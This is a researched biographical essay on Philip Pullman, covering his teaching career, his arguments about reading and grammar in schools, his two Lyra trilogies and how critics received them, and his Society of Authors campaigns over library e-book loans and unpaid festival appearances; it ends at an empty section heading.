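# Philip Pullman: schoolteacher, novelist and campaigner for authors' rights

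## Oxford, the classroom and the first books, 1965 to 1996

Philip Pullman (born 1946) is an English novelist, best known for the fantasy trilogy *His Dark Materials* and its companion, *The Book of Dust*. Exeter College, Oxford, reports that his books have sold more than 49 million copies (*Exeter College to Welcome Sir Philip Pullman*, 2025). He was president of the Society of Authors, the British writers' trade union, from 2013 to 2022. He has campaigned for authors to be paid and asked for their consent when others use their work, including when companies train AI models on books. He knew from experience how little most writing pays, since he published his first novel in 1972 but did not become a full-time writer until 1996.

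### An English degree

Pullman read English at Exeter College, Oxford, from 1965 to 1968. He was the first pupil from his school, Ysgol Ardudwy in Harlech, north Wales, to go to Oxford, according to Fox (1997) in *Authorgraph No.102*, a profile for the magazine *Books for Keeps*. He got a third-class degree, and joked to Sale (2004), in *Passed/Failed*, that the university had by then stopped giving fourths. He partly blamed himself for working in the wrong way. He also struggled with the tutorial system and its weekly essay, and thought a university with seminars would have suited him better.

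The subject itself disappointed him too. He had chosen English because he wanted to learn how to write, but the course had other aims. The morning after his final examinations he began a novel, and within minutes he ran into the problem of point of view, of where the narrator stands and where that puts the reader. He told Fox that three years of studying literature had not prepared him for it. This is a little hard on Oxford, which had never offered to train novelists, and Pullman half concedes the point. He told Cherwell, the university's student newspaper, that he would no doubt have applied for a creative writing course had one existed, but that it would not have done him much good, because people teach themselves the most important things. The books that changed his direction as a student had nothing to do with the syllabus. He found Frances Yates's study of the Renaissance philosopher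 Giordano Bruno while browsing in the public library, and Hans Jonas's *The Gnostic Religion* in a paperback shop.

As a boy he had been taught literature very differently, and much of what he has since argued about schools goes back to those lessons. When he was eight, a master called Mr Glegg at his prep school near Norwich read the class all of *The Rime of the Ancient Mariner*, Coleridge's long ballad about a cursed sailor, without stopping to explain it. Pullman told Sale that poetry, unlike quadratic equations, does a lot of its own explaining. Later, at Harlech, his English teacher Enid Jones introduced him to Milton, Wordsworth and the metaphysical poets. He learned a great many poems by heart and wrote his own in strict forms such as the sonnet and the rondeau.

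### Telling Homer to twelve-year-olds

After Oxford he worked in London at Moss Bros, a men's clothing shop, and in a library. He wrote three pages a day, a quota he has kept ever since. In 1970 he married Judith Speller, a teacher, and liked what she told him about the job. He trained at Weymouth College of Education and then taught children aged 9 to 13 at three Oxford middle schools: Ivanhoe, Bishop Kirk and Marston.

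Reference works disagree about when Pullman started teaching. The encyclopedia entry *Pullman, Philip 1946–* gives his years in schools as 1970 to 1986, while a shorter entry, *Pullman, Philip*, has 1973 to 1986. The later start looks more likely. He married in August 1970 and trained as a teacher after that. In *About Philip Pullman*, he says he became a teacher at 25, which means late 1971 at the earliest, and he usually says he taught in schools for twelve years.

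Teachers then had wide freedom over what they taught, and Pullman used his to give a year-long course in Greek myth. He described it in an autobiographical sketch, quoted at length in the blog post *Philip Pullman as teacher* (2019). The autumn term covered the births and deeds of the gods, then heroes such as Theseus, Jason and Oedipus. In the second term he went from the origins of the Trojan War through the whole of the *Iliad*, and in the third he told the *Odyssey*. He took his material from Robert Graves's two-volume collection and the Penguin prose translations of Homer, and prepared each story until he could stand up and tell it rather than read it aloud. He taught three classes of twelve- and thirteen-year-olds a year for twelve years, and reckoned that he had told every story thirty-six times.

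It is hard to know how good a teacher he was. In the sketch he says he thinks he did the work well, but he told Fox he was "a rotten teacher", occasionally brilliant, usually outside the classroom, and unreliable. There is better evidence of what the course did for Pullman. He thought the storyteller was the one who really benefited, because each repetition let him try out the wording, watch the listeners and adjust the timing and pace. He compared this to the apprenticeship Homer must have served. Asked in Michigan Public's *The Golden Compass turns 20* (2015) whether teaching had taught him to write for children, he answered "yes and no". He said he knew how children of that age talk and play, but he does not write for any particular age.

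### From the school hall to *Count Karlstein*

His first two novels were for adults. *The Haunted Storm* (1972) is a realistic story about a young man growing up, with a climax in a ruined temple of the Roman god Mithras. In *Galatea*, which Gollancz published in 1978, a flautist searches for his missing wife and wanders into a country of lost cities, monsters and zombies. Pullman has said he cannot categorise *Galatea* and is still proud of it. He also published a schoolbook, *Ancient Civilizations*, in 1978.

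After *Galatea* he began to write and produce plays for his pupils, and this work led him to become a children's author. The clearest example is *Count Karlstein*, which he first wrote to be performed at Bishop Kirk, according to WordDisk's *Count Karlstein*. The story takes place in a Swiss village in 1816. The Count gained his fortune by promising Zamiel, the Demon Huntsman, a human sacrifice on All Souls' Eve ten years later. That date is now close, and he plans to hand over his two young nieces. A fourteen-year-old servant girl and an English tutor set out to stop him.

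This suited a school hall because the audience knows the deadline from early on, the villain is fun to play, and the heroine is barely older than the cast. Parents and children sat together, and Pullman told Cherwell that writing for both at once was a "blessing" which led him into children's books. A school playwright also finds out the same evening which jokes and frights have failed.

In 1982 Chatto & Windus published the story as a novel, his first for children. Fox heard voices "talking, laughing, arguing" throughout Pullman's fiction and traced some of them to the school plays, which suggests that dialogue carried over best from stage to page. In 1991 Pullman told the story a third time, in an illustrated version for younger readers. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Pullman, Philip* describes the wording as entirely different. The plot had stayed intact through two complete changes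 of wording, much as the plot of the *Odyssey* had in his classroom. Pullman thinks of fairy tales in the same way, and told Cherwell that a printed tale by the Grimms is only the record of one performance on one occasion.

*The Ruby in the Smoke* (1985) also grew out of a school play, according to his publisher Scholastic. Its heroine, Sally Lockhart, is a sixteen-year-old orphan in Victorian London who knows about business, military strategy and firearms. Her search for a lost jewel draws her into the opium trade. Pullman thought he first found his voice as a children's author with this book. Three more Sally Lockhart novels followed: *The Shadow in the Plate* (1986, later *The Shadow in the North*), *The Tiger in the Well* (1990) and *The Tin Princess* (1994).

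He left school teaching in 1986, soon after the first of them came out. He then became a part-time lecturer at Westminster College, Oxford, which trained teachers, and gave courses on the Victorian novel, the folk tale and how words and pictures fit together. According to his website, he started there in 1986 and stayed for eight years, but 1988 to 1996 fits the other evidence better. TES's *Innocent abroad* reported that he had "just stopped" teaching at the college in July 1996, the week he won the Carnegie Medal for *Northern Lights*, the first volume of *His Dark Materials*. Before that novel's success, he said, publishing had felt like throwing a stone into a swamp and hearing the frogs croak on. Its success made it possible for him to write full time.

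### Stories before analysis

Pullman made most of his public arguments about schools after he had stopped teaching in them. In 1988 Parliament created a National Curriculum for England, which set what children should learn and at what age. National tests, known as SATs, and league tables that ranked schools by their results came with it. Pullman wrote in the autobiographical sketch that under these rules he "would be forbidden" to teach his Greek course, not merely discouraged from it. He never taught in a school under the system he attacks, but he spent eight years teaching people who were about to do so.

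His argument begins with the moral education a story gives a child. In *Here lieth the delights of pity, shame and rapture* (Pullman, 2005), an article drawn from a lecture at the University of East Anglia, he borrows a description of the theatre as a "great School of Morals" from the Norwich tomb of an actress who died in 1801. In his example, from Jane Austen, Emma is thoughtlessly rude to poor, elderly Miss Bates and Mr Knightley rebukes her. The reader shares Emma's shame and learns something about cruelty that no rule would have taught as well. But this happens only if the reader is absorbed, and nobody can be absorbed on command, so he insists that the way in is "through the gateway of delight".

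He admits that he cannot prove any of this with numbers and that the only evidence may be anecdotal. He also responds to the objection from literary theory that such a school merely teaches the manners of those who could afford a ticket. He accepts part of this, since moral views do change and the audiences of 1801 would have found our views deranged. But he answers that reading is like a conversation, in which the reader can disagree with the book and later change their mind about it.

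Pullman thinks English schools teach reading in the wrong order, because delight has to come first. In *Give them a taste of honey* (2002), he went through the reading sections of the National Literacy Strategy, the government's guidance on teaching English, and listed the verbs for what children should do with a text. He found 72, including predict, infer, deduce and synthesise, but not "enjoy". In his Isis Lecture of 2003 he turned to the reading journals that pupils had to keep. Bernstein, in *Teaching and Storytelling*, quotes some of the tasks, such as summing up a whole plot in fifty words, or picking a descriptive word and looking up five synonyms and antonyms for it. Pullman worried about the relationship this sets up between child and book. Nursery World's *Quote of the week* reprinted his fear that the result would be children who can make the right noises when they see print "but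 who hate reading".

He had the same complaint about writing. A teacher asked him for advice on a national test that gave children 15 minutes to plan a story and 45 to write it. He told her to have them write the story first and the plan afterwards so that the two would match, though he called this cheating. He works the same way himself, and told Cherwell that the time to write a plan is after you have written the book.

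Pullman's argument in the 2002 essay is weakest on grammar. He argues that spelling and grammar cannot be basic, because a writer can correct them at the proof stage, whereas nobody can add the joy of discovery at the last minute. The linguist Hudson replied in *No grammar no tools* that Pullman plainly knows his grammar already, since he counts 72 verbs and objects to a misused noun. Most people struggle with grammar at every stage, Hudson wrote, and a wonderful idea is no use to someone who cannot put it into words. This seems right, because a beginner may have to learn grammar early even if an expert can leave correcting it until last.

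Pullman's later position was more careful. When the journalist Charles Moore accused him of trashing grammar, he answered in a letter to the *Spectator*. In *Grammar's wisdom*, Pullman argued that what matters is when grammar is taught. He said small children need talk, nursery rhymes and clapping games, and pick up the rules of language by joining in. Explicit grammar helps once pupils can handle abstraction, and he thought sixth-formers could absorb in a week what younger children cannot grasp at all.

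Some teachers dispute even this. The blog post *Can grammar teaching improve pupils writing* reports one teacher's experience that pupils who knew grammar so well they no longer had to think about it had an enormous advantage in writing about complex ideas. Controlled research has mostly not supported that view. A systematic review announced by the University of York (2005) found no evidence that teaching word order or syntax improved the writing of 5- to 16-year-olds, though it found some evidence for sentence combining, in which pupils join short sentences into longer ones. A later randomised trial of 1,736 children aged six and seven in 70 schools found no significant gain in story writing from a new grammar programme, but encouraging results for making sentences, according to the University of York's *Study casts doubt on benefits of grammar teaching* (2022).

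These findings support Pullman less than they may appear to. The trial compared the new programme with the schools' usual grammar lessons, so it could not show what happens to children who have no grammar lessons. Sentence combining, the technique that did best in the review, is a structured exercise. Neither study tested his idea of leaving grammar to the sixth form. The case for structured teaching is stronger still in early reading, when children must learn to decode a text before they can delight in reading it. Research supports a specific and important role at this stage for phonics, the teaching of which letters stand for which sounds.

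Pullman also pressed his case with ministers. *What's reading for anyway?* (Gibbons, 2004) names him as one of five well-known children's writers who met the education minister, Charles Clarke. In July 2018 he accused the government of an exams "fetish" that was ruining children's lives (*Philip Pullman*, TES, 2018). The Department for Education replied that it too wanted children to love reading, and that assessments help to make sure they are taught well (reproduced in the blog post *Philip Pullman and the Drafters*, 2018).

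Official opinion on grammar has since moved some way towards Pullman's. In November 2025 an independent review of the curriculum recommended that primary schools teach "grammar in use rather than grammar in theory", and that some content be moved to later years or dropped, TES reported. The government broadly accepted the review's direction, according to Leader magazine (2026). The teachers' union welcomed the retreat from rote grammar in NEU's *Final report of the independent Curriculum and Assessment Review*, but objected that statutory tests in primary schools would stay. The government also plans to add a compulsory reading test in Year 8, according to The Key's *Curriculum and assessment review*. Children in that year are twelve and thirteen, the age at which Pullman's pupils spent a year listening to the Greek myths.

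## The two Lyra trilogies: what they say, how they were received and what they won

Lyra Belacqua, the heroine of Pullman's two best-known trilogies, is eleven when the story begins, about the age of the children he used to teach. He told the American broadcaster NPR in 2025 that it had been fascinating to watch his pupils "leaving innocence behind" (WHQR, *We met Lyra in 'The Golden Compass.'*). Pullman thinks this change is a gain, though many classic children's books treat it as a loss, and most of his argument about knowledge and authority follows from that view.

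### Lyra's world and the six novels

*His Dark Materials* consists of *Northern Lights* (1995; *The Golden Compass* in the United States), *The Subtle Knife* (1997) and *The Amber Spyglass* (2000). Lyra lives in the Oxford of a parallel universe that has zeppelins and no cars. Everyone there has a dæmon (pronounced "demon"), the person's soul living outside the body as an animal. A child's dæmon changes shape at will, then settles into a single shape at puberty. Person and dæmon suffer agony if anything pulls them far apart, and normally they die together. Lyra's dæmon is Pantalaimon, or Pan, who settles as a pine marten.

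The Magisterium is the church authority that rules this world. Pullman made it part Catholic and part Protestant. It is organised like the Catholic Church, but a pope named John Calvin moved its seat from Rome to Geneva. It worries most about Dust, particles linked to consciousness that gather on adults far more than on children. The Magisterium believes Dust is evidence of original sin, the guilt that all people supposedly inherit from Adam and Eve.

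In *Northern Lights*, kidnappers funded by the church take Lyra's friend Roger to an Arctic research station, where staff cut children away from their dæmons before puberty. Lyra travels north with an alethiometer, a compass-like instrument that gives truthful answers to anyone who can read its symbols, and helps to free the children. She also learns that Mrs Coulter, who runs the project, is her mother. Her father, Lord Asriel, then kills Roger by severing him from his dæmon to release enough energy to open a way into another universe.

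In *The Subtle Knife* Lyra meets Will Parry, a boy from our Oxford, who acquires a knife that can cut windows between worlds. By *The Amber Spyglass* the church wants Lyra dead because a prophecy names her as the second Eve. She and Will release the ghosts from the land of the dead. They also free the Authority, an ancient and feeble angel whom the churches worship as God, and he dies in the open air. Lyra and Will fall in love, but Dust is leaking away through the windows, and all but one must be closed. Neither can live a full life in the other's world, so they must part for good.

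The second trilogy, *The Book of Dust*, starts before the first and ends after it. In *La Belle Sauvage* (2017), a boy called Malcolm Polstead rescues the infant Lyra when the Thames floods. In *The Secret Commonwealth* (2019), set about twenty years later, Lyra is a student, and she and Pan can hardly bear each other. He has never quite forgiven her for leaving him behind when she entered the land of the dead, and he loathes the philosophy she has taken up. He leaves to find what he calls her lost imagination, and she follows him across Europe and Asia. In *The Rose Field* (October 2025), Lyra, Pan and Malcolm, now a scholar and a spy, converge on a red building in the desert of Karamakan. It contains a window into a world of roses whose oil has some connection with Dust, and the Magisterium's army is on its way there. Pullman also wrote five short companion books.

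### The Fall as a gain in knowledge

Pullman took his plot and his title from *Paradise Lost*, Milton's epic about Satan's rebellion and the temptation of Eve, which he had first read at school. Milton treats the eating of the forbidden fruit as a catastrophe, but Pullman presents it as a good thing. The poet William Blake said that Milton was of the Devil's party without knowing it, and Pullman says that he is of the Devil's party and knows it.

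The reversal depends on what Dust is. The Magisterium reasons that Dust gathers on people as they leave childhood and lose their innocence, and that Adam and Eve ended human innocence by sinning. It concludes that Dust is the physical trace of sin, and that an operation done early enough will spare a child from it. Pullman agrees that Dust gathers as children grow up, but not that it is a trace of sin. In a passage Walsh quotes in *Why Philip Pullman’s Books Are More Important Than Ever*, an angel tells the children that conscious beings make Dust "by thinking and feeling and reflecting" and by passing on wisdom. The church has therefore been trying to cut thought out of children. An authority that forbids knowledge does harm even when it sincerely means to protect people, because it can preserve their innocence only by keeping them ignorant.

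Inventing particles that support this view does not prove it. A Christian might answer that the sin in Genesis was disobedience, not thinking. But Pullman also objects to the idea that growing up is a fall from grace, which he finds in children's books as well as in theology. He sees it in C. S. Lewis's Narnia stories, where Susan loses her place in Narnia once she takes an interest in lipstick and invitations. Prospect's *Philip Pullman, beyond childhood and evil* (2025) cites Pullman's description of the stories as "dodgy and dishonest".

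He also borrowed from *On the Marionette Theatre*, an essay by the German writer Heinrich von Kleist. A dancer in the essay claims that puppets move more gracefully than people because they have no self-consciousness. He says that people lost this grace in Eden and cannot go back to it, but may regain it through greater knowledge. Lyra follows a similar course with the alethiometer, which she reads by instinct as a child. At the end of *The Amber Spyglass* she loses this ability and resolves to relearn it through study.

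Knowledge also does harm in these books. Asriel murders a child to advance his research, and the clever men who made the subtle knife let loose Spectres, creatures that eat the souls of adults. Walsh sees Mrs Coulter as an example of science without ethics joined to religious fundamentalism. The first trilogy therefore already contained grounds for criticising cold reason, although few of its early critics looked for them.

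### A second target

Pullman takes up that case in *The Secret Commonwealth*. Lyra is captivated by a German novel that glorifies extreme rationality and has a cult following among her fellow students. She also reads a philosopher who insists that dæmons do not exist. In *Putting Away Childish Things*, Davies (2026) finds it startling that the brash storyteller of the first trilogy has become an unhappy sceptic who dismisses "the world of dreams and occult significances" as childish. Lyra herself says that exalting reason has made her unhappier than she has ever been.

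Pullman objects to a rationalism that counts only one kind of truth. At the novel's launch, according to For Reading Addicts, he quoted Blake's prayer to be kept from "Single vision & Newtons sleep". He explained single vision as seeing only what can be measured, and said that people obsessed with it forget there are other ways of being true. Prospect makes a similar point about Lyra, whose mistake is to go on thinking in a child's absolutes, exchanging one complete explanation of the world for another.

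Pullman treats imagination as a form of perception, not as making things up. Lyra comes to think that it lets her "see connections between things, connections otherwise invisible", a line Claire Hennessy quotes in The Irish Times' *The Rose Field by Philip Pullman* (2025). Elsewhere in the novel it means seeing real things fully, with all their contexts and meanings. On this view, a person without imagination sees less of the truth while believing that they see more. The alethiometer, the instrument that supplied Lyra with meanings, is destroyed in the opening pages of *The Rose Field*. She feels oddly free, and now has to find meanings without it.

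*‘Send in the gryphons’* (Mabey and Daly Sadgrove, 2025) quotes a line in which Lyra also reflects that there would be no meaning unless she were "part of the process". If the observer helps to create the meaning, a rationalist will ask how to tell a real connection from an imagined one, since conspiracy theorists see hidden connections too. Pullman does not entirely resolve this difficulty. He also makes his argument easier by setting it in a world where anyone can see a dæmon and talk to it. A philosopher who denies that dæmons exist there is being obtuse, but a sceptic about the soul in our world is in a much stronger position.

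Money is the third threat to the imagination in the later books. In Penguin Random House's *Philip Pullman Announces Epic Finale to Lyra's Story* (2025), Pullman says that power is seeping away from old institutions and governments and reappearing as capital, development and commerce. Nicolette Jones noticed the change in The Spectator's *Farewell to Lyra* (2025). In *The Rose Field*, the Magisterium now resembles an authoritarian state at least as much as a church. It suspends civil law, puts displaced people in camps, profits from property development and works alongside the corporation Thuringia Potash.

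### Do the books attack Christianity?

The journalist Peter Hitchens called Pullman the most dangerous author in Britain. In a passage quoted in Catholic Education Resource Center's *Philip Pullman and the Seduction of Children*, Hitchens described him as "the anti-Lewis" and the writer atheists would have prayed for "if atheists prayed". The article adds that most atheists write academic treatises the general public will never read, whereas Pullman uses children's books to stir up rebellion against God. Michael Nazir-Ali, a former Anglican bishop, complained more narrowly in *Philip Pullman Siding with Satan* that the Christian God is "singled out for oblivion".

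The Catholic writer Leonie Caldecott is best known in this dispute for a joke. When some parents in South Carolina wanted Harry Potter banned from schools, she wrote in the *Catholic Herald* that other books, including Pullman's, were far more worthy of the bonfire. She was making fun of the parents' choice of target, and it is unfair to quote her as a book-burner. But she meant the criticism, and called his work the stuff of nightmares. Pullman was delighted and asked his publishers to print her words in his next book, which he says they did. Hitchens recalled in the *Catholic Herald* that Pullman had also promised to put the "most dangerous author" line on his covers, and that it never appeared. By then Hitchens had read a later book, and he formally withdrew the title because he no longer considered Pullman dangerous.

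Rowan Williams, then Archbishop of Canterbury, read the story very differently. He called the National Theatre's stage version a "near miraculous triumph", according to Ekklesia's *Williams praises author accused of blashemy* (2004), and recommended the books for religious education lessons. Williams argued that Pullman was attacking dogmatism and the use of religion to oppress people, which Christians should also oppose. According to SermonAudio's *Atheist helps understanding of theology, says Archbishop of Canterbury*, he rejected Pullman's atheism but valued an author who took the church seriously and was looking for a way to talk about human worth without God.

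The plot partly supports Williams. The Authority did not create the universe. He was the first angel and lied to those who came after him, so the being who dies is an impostor, not the creator Christians worship. But Pullman puts no true God in his place. The Authority's regent, Metatron, has planted monotheistic religions across the universes, presumably including ours. Mary Malone, a physicist from our world who used to be a nun, tells Lyra and Will that Christianity is "a very powerful and convincing mistake". Her objection is to the belief itself and does not depend on how priests behave.

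Pullman has described the books' subject in different ways. He once said he was surprised to have attracted so little criticism when Harry Potter attracted so much, given that "my books are about killing God". In the 2025 NPR interview he said that he had always been writing about "the politics of religion", and much less about faith or theology. By religion he meant any pronouncement from an authority that allows no denial. This definition fits the Magisterium well. It also partly answers Nazir-Ali, since Pullman has made the same complaint about politicians who invoke "the will of the people". But "the politics of religion" is hard to accept as a full description of a trilogy whose central subject is original sin.

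Hitchens and his allies were therefore right that the books reject Christian belief, and Williams was right that they mainly attack coercion. Film and television companies have preferred to stress Williams's point. Jane Tranter, executive producer of the television series, said that the religious controversy was not relevant to the books. *The Philip Pullman Dilemma*, in First Things, suggested that revenue was part of the reason for the companies' emphasis.

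### Critics on *The Rose Field*

Pullman called *The Rose Field* part thriller and part *Bildungsroman*, a novel about growing up. Many reviewers loved it. Philip Womack in the *Telegraph* thought it "magnificent", according to The Week's *The Rose Field*, and Hennessy called it "an exquisite pleasure". Baker (2026), in *Review of The Rose Field*, admired how Lyra and Malcolm revise their earlier certainties as they mature, and found the book's questions about consciousness and meaning exciting in themselves.

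Even some admirers of *The Rose Field* criticised its structure. Sarah Crown in the *Guardian* noted minor characters without a clear purpose and narrative "cul-de-sacs", though she thought the story strong enough to carry the reader through them. Jones suggested taking notes. She pointed out that Lyra tells an angel that a good liar includes just enough detail, which Pullman does not always manage over 620 pages. Publishers Weekly's *The Rose Field (The Book of Dust #3)* (2025) called the book "meandering" and its resolution less polished than that of the first trilogy, but credited it with subtler evils and deeper inner growth.

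Other reviewers were disappointed. Ho (2025), in *Philip Pullman's The Rose Field is full of thorns*, found the book "deeply unsatisfying". She felt that Pullman undermines the original trilogy while still relying on it, and that he sidelines characters readers love. One review excerpted in Book Marks' *The Rose Field* objects that he crams in climate change, migration, fascism and much else, and treats them shallowly. Claire Mabey, discussing the book with Freya Daly Sadgrove, disliked a scene in which Malcolm lectures Lyra about "binary absolutism" when she might have worked it out for herself. The scene sits awkwardly with Pullman's own advice to schools, repeated over decades, to trust the story and leave the explaining until later.

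Mabey's most serious complaint concerned the windows. Lyra and Will gave each other up because open windows drained the worlds of Dust, so Mabey asked what the separation was for if windows may stay open after all. Critics who defend the book's loose ends usually say that adult life has them too. Crown thought that they were deliberate and that grown-ups have to do without storybook endings. That is a fair defence of an open ending, and of Pullman's refusal to say finally what Dust is, but it does not really answer Mabey, who was asking about a rule on which the most painful scene in the earlier trilogy depends. The Atlantic's *The Realist Magic of Philip Pullman* (2025) calls his world-building "spotty, probably intentionally so", and his magic wild rather than systematic like that of other fantasy writers. Readers are less likely to forgive vagueness about why Lyra lost Will than about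 how witches fly on branches of cloud-pine.

Daly Sadgrove was more forgiving. She agreed that the adult Lyra is duller than the child but thought this was realistic. She remembered being twelve and suddenly finding she could no longer play, and said that much of the new trilogy felt like living in that moment. By the end of the conversation, Mabey wondered whether she herself had just wanted young Lyra back.

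### Prizes, adaptations and sales

Pullman's early prizes came from people who knew children's books well. *Northern Lights*, the novel that let him give up teaching, won the Carnegie Medal for 1995, which librarians award for an outstanding book for young readers. It also shared the *Guardian* children's fiction prize, for which, unusually, other children's authors choose the winner.

*The Amber Spyglass* won the Whitbread Book of the Year award for 2001, the first children's book to do so. The judges chose the overall winner from the winners of several categories, so it was competing with books written for adults. The Booker Prize judges had also longlisted it, and Davies says no other children's novel has ever got that far. These results supported Pullman's long-held view that "children's author" is a label for booksellers, not a measure of a book's quality.

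Two later honours recognised his work as a whole. In 2005 he and the Japanese illustrator Ryōji Arai shared the Swedish government's Astrid Lindgren Memorial Award, which honours lasting contributions to literature for the young and was worth 5 million kronor (about £385,000). He received a knighthood for services to literature in the 2019 New Year Honours. *Northern Lights* also won the "Carnegie of Carnegies" in 2007, twelve years after publication, in an online public vote marking the Carnegie Medal's seventieth anniversary. Librarians had chosen the book for the original medal, and judges put it on the anniversary shortlist of ten past winners.

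Nicholas Hytner directed the two-part, six-hour stage version at the National Theatre in December 2003, and it did well enough for a second run a year later. In the film of *The Golden Compass* (2007), the film-makers obscured the religious theme to avoid giving offence, but the Catholic League, an American pressure group, still called for a boycott and described the trilogy as "atheism for kids". American takings disappointed the studio, and it never made the planned sequels. The actor Sam Elliott blamed the church, while a *Guardian* critic thought poor reviews were a more likely cause. The BBC and HBO then adapted all three novels for television between 2019 and 2023, in a version that The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction considers faithful to the books.

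Exeter College says Pullman's books have sold 49 million copies in total, but in 2025 Penguin Random House gave the same figure for just *His Dark Materials* and the first two volumes of *The Book of Dust*. The publisher's figure is hard to reconcile with the 22 million still being quoted for *His Dark Materials* in 2024, because the two newer books would have had to outsell the original three. Prospect credits the first trilogy alone with more than 50 million, which looks like a mistake, since The Atlantic gives about the same number for both trilogies combined. Whatever the exact number, Pullman had sold enough books to be heard when he began to complain about how little other authors earn.

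## What authors are owed: his campaigns for payment and consent

Pullman was working for other authors well before his own books sold in large numbers. He joined the Society of Authors in about 1987, and in 1991, four years before *Northern Lights*, he joined the committee of its group for children's writers and illustrators. He could not yet live by his novels, and few authors ever can. World IP Review's *‘Acid rain’ of online piracy dissolving copyright* reports that a 2018 survey by the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society put the median earnings of a British author from writing at £10,500 a year.

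### From committee member to president

The Society of Authors dates from 1884 and represents illustrators and literary translators as well as writers. Its members mostly work freelance, so it has no single employer to negotiate a wage with and has to press publishers, festivals and governments separately.

Pullman was elected in 1999 to the management committee of the Society of Authors, which decides the Society's policy, and chaired it for two terms from 2001, The Bookseller reported. He joined the Society's council in 2004. In August 2013 he succeeded the crime novelist P. D. James as president, a post first held by Tennyson. The president is an ambassador with no executive power, so Pullman had more formal influence over policy as chair. But the presidency suited a famous writer who was willing to complain in public. When the Society announced his appointment, he said that publishing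 and reading were going through one of their greatest revolutions, according to Exeter College, Oxford's *Philip Pullman made Society of Authors’ new president* (2013). He resigned as president in 2022.

Pullman argued throughout that authors must be paid fairly for their work. This principle combines three claims. Authors may deserve payment when somebody uses an existing book, as a library does when it lends one. They may also deserve payment for new work, such as giving a talk. And they may have the right to refuse, whatever the price. Pullman tends to treat all three as plain fairness, but meeting one doesn't guarantee the others. A library can pay authors for loans without seeking their consent, and a festival can invite them to speak for free.

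### A few pence a loan

Public Lending Right (PLR), created by an Act of Parliament in 1979, is the British scheme under which the state pays authors a small sum each time a library lends their book. Officials estimate how often libraries across the country have lent each registered book, then set a rate per loan based on the size of the government's fund and the number of loans, according to DCMS (2020), the government department responsible for the scheme. The recommended rate for 2013 was 6.2p, up from 6.05p, according to The Bookseller's *Solomon warns on PLR*. A government official attributed the rise partly to cheaper administration and partly to a fall in estimated loans.

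When Pullman took up the issue in June 2013, as president-elect, authors received nothing for e-book loans. Suppose libraries lend a novelist's books 5,000 times in a year. At 6.2p a loan, she receives £310. If 1,000 of those loans are e-books instead, she receives £248, although her books are borrowed just as often.

The Society believed that authors were also losing money on the original sale. Publishers were treating the money they received for library e-books as income from sales. The Society thought it was income from licences, of which an author's contract usually gives a larger share. It had a reasonable case, because a library e-book is not much like a book bought outright. The borrower's copy stops working after a set time, and only one reader can have it at once. The Society estimated that the two problems together could cost an author up to two-thirds of the income from the sale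 and loan of a printed book, according to infoDOCKET's *eBooks in UK Libraries* (2013). Pullman called for authors to "be paid fairly" and wrote to the big publishers, including Random House, according to Engadget's *Philip Pullman argues that authors are being shortchanged on e-book loans* (2013). Random House is now part of the group that publishes *The Book of Dust*.

The government was slow to extend the scheme. It added audiobooks in July 2014, but this did little for e-book authors. Borrowers downloaded nearly all e-books away from library premises, and officials were still looking for a way round the legal obstacles to paying for such loans, according to London Freelance Branch's *Online only, so far*. Parliament extended the scheme to e-books in the Digital Economy Act 2017. Even then, the Society gave its members a template letter, reprinted by London Freelance Branch (2018), asking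 the minister, Matt Hancock, not to delay the change.

This was a victory for the principle that an e-book loan is a use like any other, but it did not necessarily bring authors more money. The government pays for all loans from one fund, so adding e-books without enlarging the fund only divides the same money differently. Pullman himself had little to gain either way. No one can now receive more than £6,600 a year, according to the British Library's *Public Lending Right (PLR)*, and an author with his sales presumably reaches that limit on printed books alone.

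Public Lending Right pays British authors for library loans but does not let them forbid lending, a power Pullman did not ask for. Pinsent Masons' *Government may be in breach of EU copyright laws* explains that the European law that then applied in Britain generally gave authors an exclusive right to permit or forbid the lending of their books. Governments could, however, replace that right with a payment for public library loans.

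Two of Pullman's best-known campaigns were mainly on behalf of readers, and in neither did he ask for money for authors. In 2008 he led authors' opposition to a plan by publishers to print recommended ages on the covers of children's books. He thought the ages would put off children who might otherwise have enjoyed the books. He also thought of libraries as allies, and in 2011 he spoke against Oxfordshire County Council's plan to stop funding nearly half of its libraries.

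### An hour on stage

On 13 January 2016 Pullman announced on Twitter that he had resigned as patron of the Oxford Literary Festival because it did not pay its speakers. He had held the post for five years and had long tried to change the policy from inside. A week earlier, he and the Society had published an open letter to the publishers' trade bodies about fair payment, according to The Millions' *His Dark Resignation* (2016).

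Pullman objected to the Oxford Literary Festival's refusal to pay authors for their labour. He told Clark (2016), in *Philip Pullman quits as Oxford Literary Festival refuses to pay*, that authors were the only reason people bought tickets, and that the festival paid everyone else "from the cleaners to the people who put up the marquees". The festival had once been small and informal, but he complained in Books+Publishing's *Pullman resigns as Oxford Literary Festival patron over refusal to pay authors* (2016) that it had become much grander, with a large array of corporate sponsors, and contrasted its "black tie dinners" with its unpaid speakers. The novelist Robert Harris recalled a recent event where people in the front row paid £50 each and he received a mug.

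Authors can sell books at festivals, but Danuta Kean, a publishing expert, told Clark that these sales were negligible, and an hour's talk usually takes up a whole day with preparation and travel. The festival also asked its unpaid speakers not to appear at any other event within 45 miles for 30 days.

The organisers had a better argument about what they could afford. In the Oxford Literary Festival's *Festival statement on author payments*, they pointed out that the festival was a charity with no public funding and had to raise another £20 from sponsors and donors for every £12 ticket. It lost £18,000 in 2014. It had no full-time staff and relied on 40 volunteers, so Pullman was not quite right that everyone else was paid. Paying 500 speakers would add £75,000, or 15%, to the festival's costs. More than half of the speakers were little known or just starting out, and the organisers feared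 having to invite fewer of these.

The Oxford Literary Festival found the money within the year. In *Festival announces payment of author fees for 2017*, it promised every author £150 from 2017 onwards and said it had "rebalanced" its budgets. The fee matched its earlier estimate of £75,000 for 500 speakers. Pullman was "extremely pleased", according to London Freelance Branch's *Their Paid Appearances*.

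The Society was less pleased. It calculated that £150 a day amounted to a salary of £13,500 a year, and told The Bookseller that £415 to £610 would be more suitable. On the festival's own figures, those fees would have cost £207,500 to £305,000 and raised its total costs by 40 to 60%. The organisers' fears about unknown writers would have been much more plausible at those rates.

Pullman deserves only part of the credit, because other festivals were already paying authors. The Society had consulted 17 of them and found that 12 paid, mostly between £150 and £200. But his resignation made the subject news, and several well-known novelists then called for a boycott of festivals that did not pay. Festivals need authors, who can refuse to appear, but authors could not protest against e-book lending by withholding books they had already written. This may be why he won the argument with Oxford in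 less than a year, while authors waited four years for an Act of Parliament on e-book loans.

### Copying without asking

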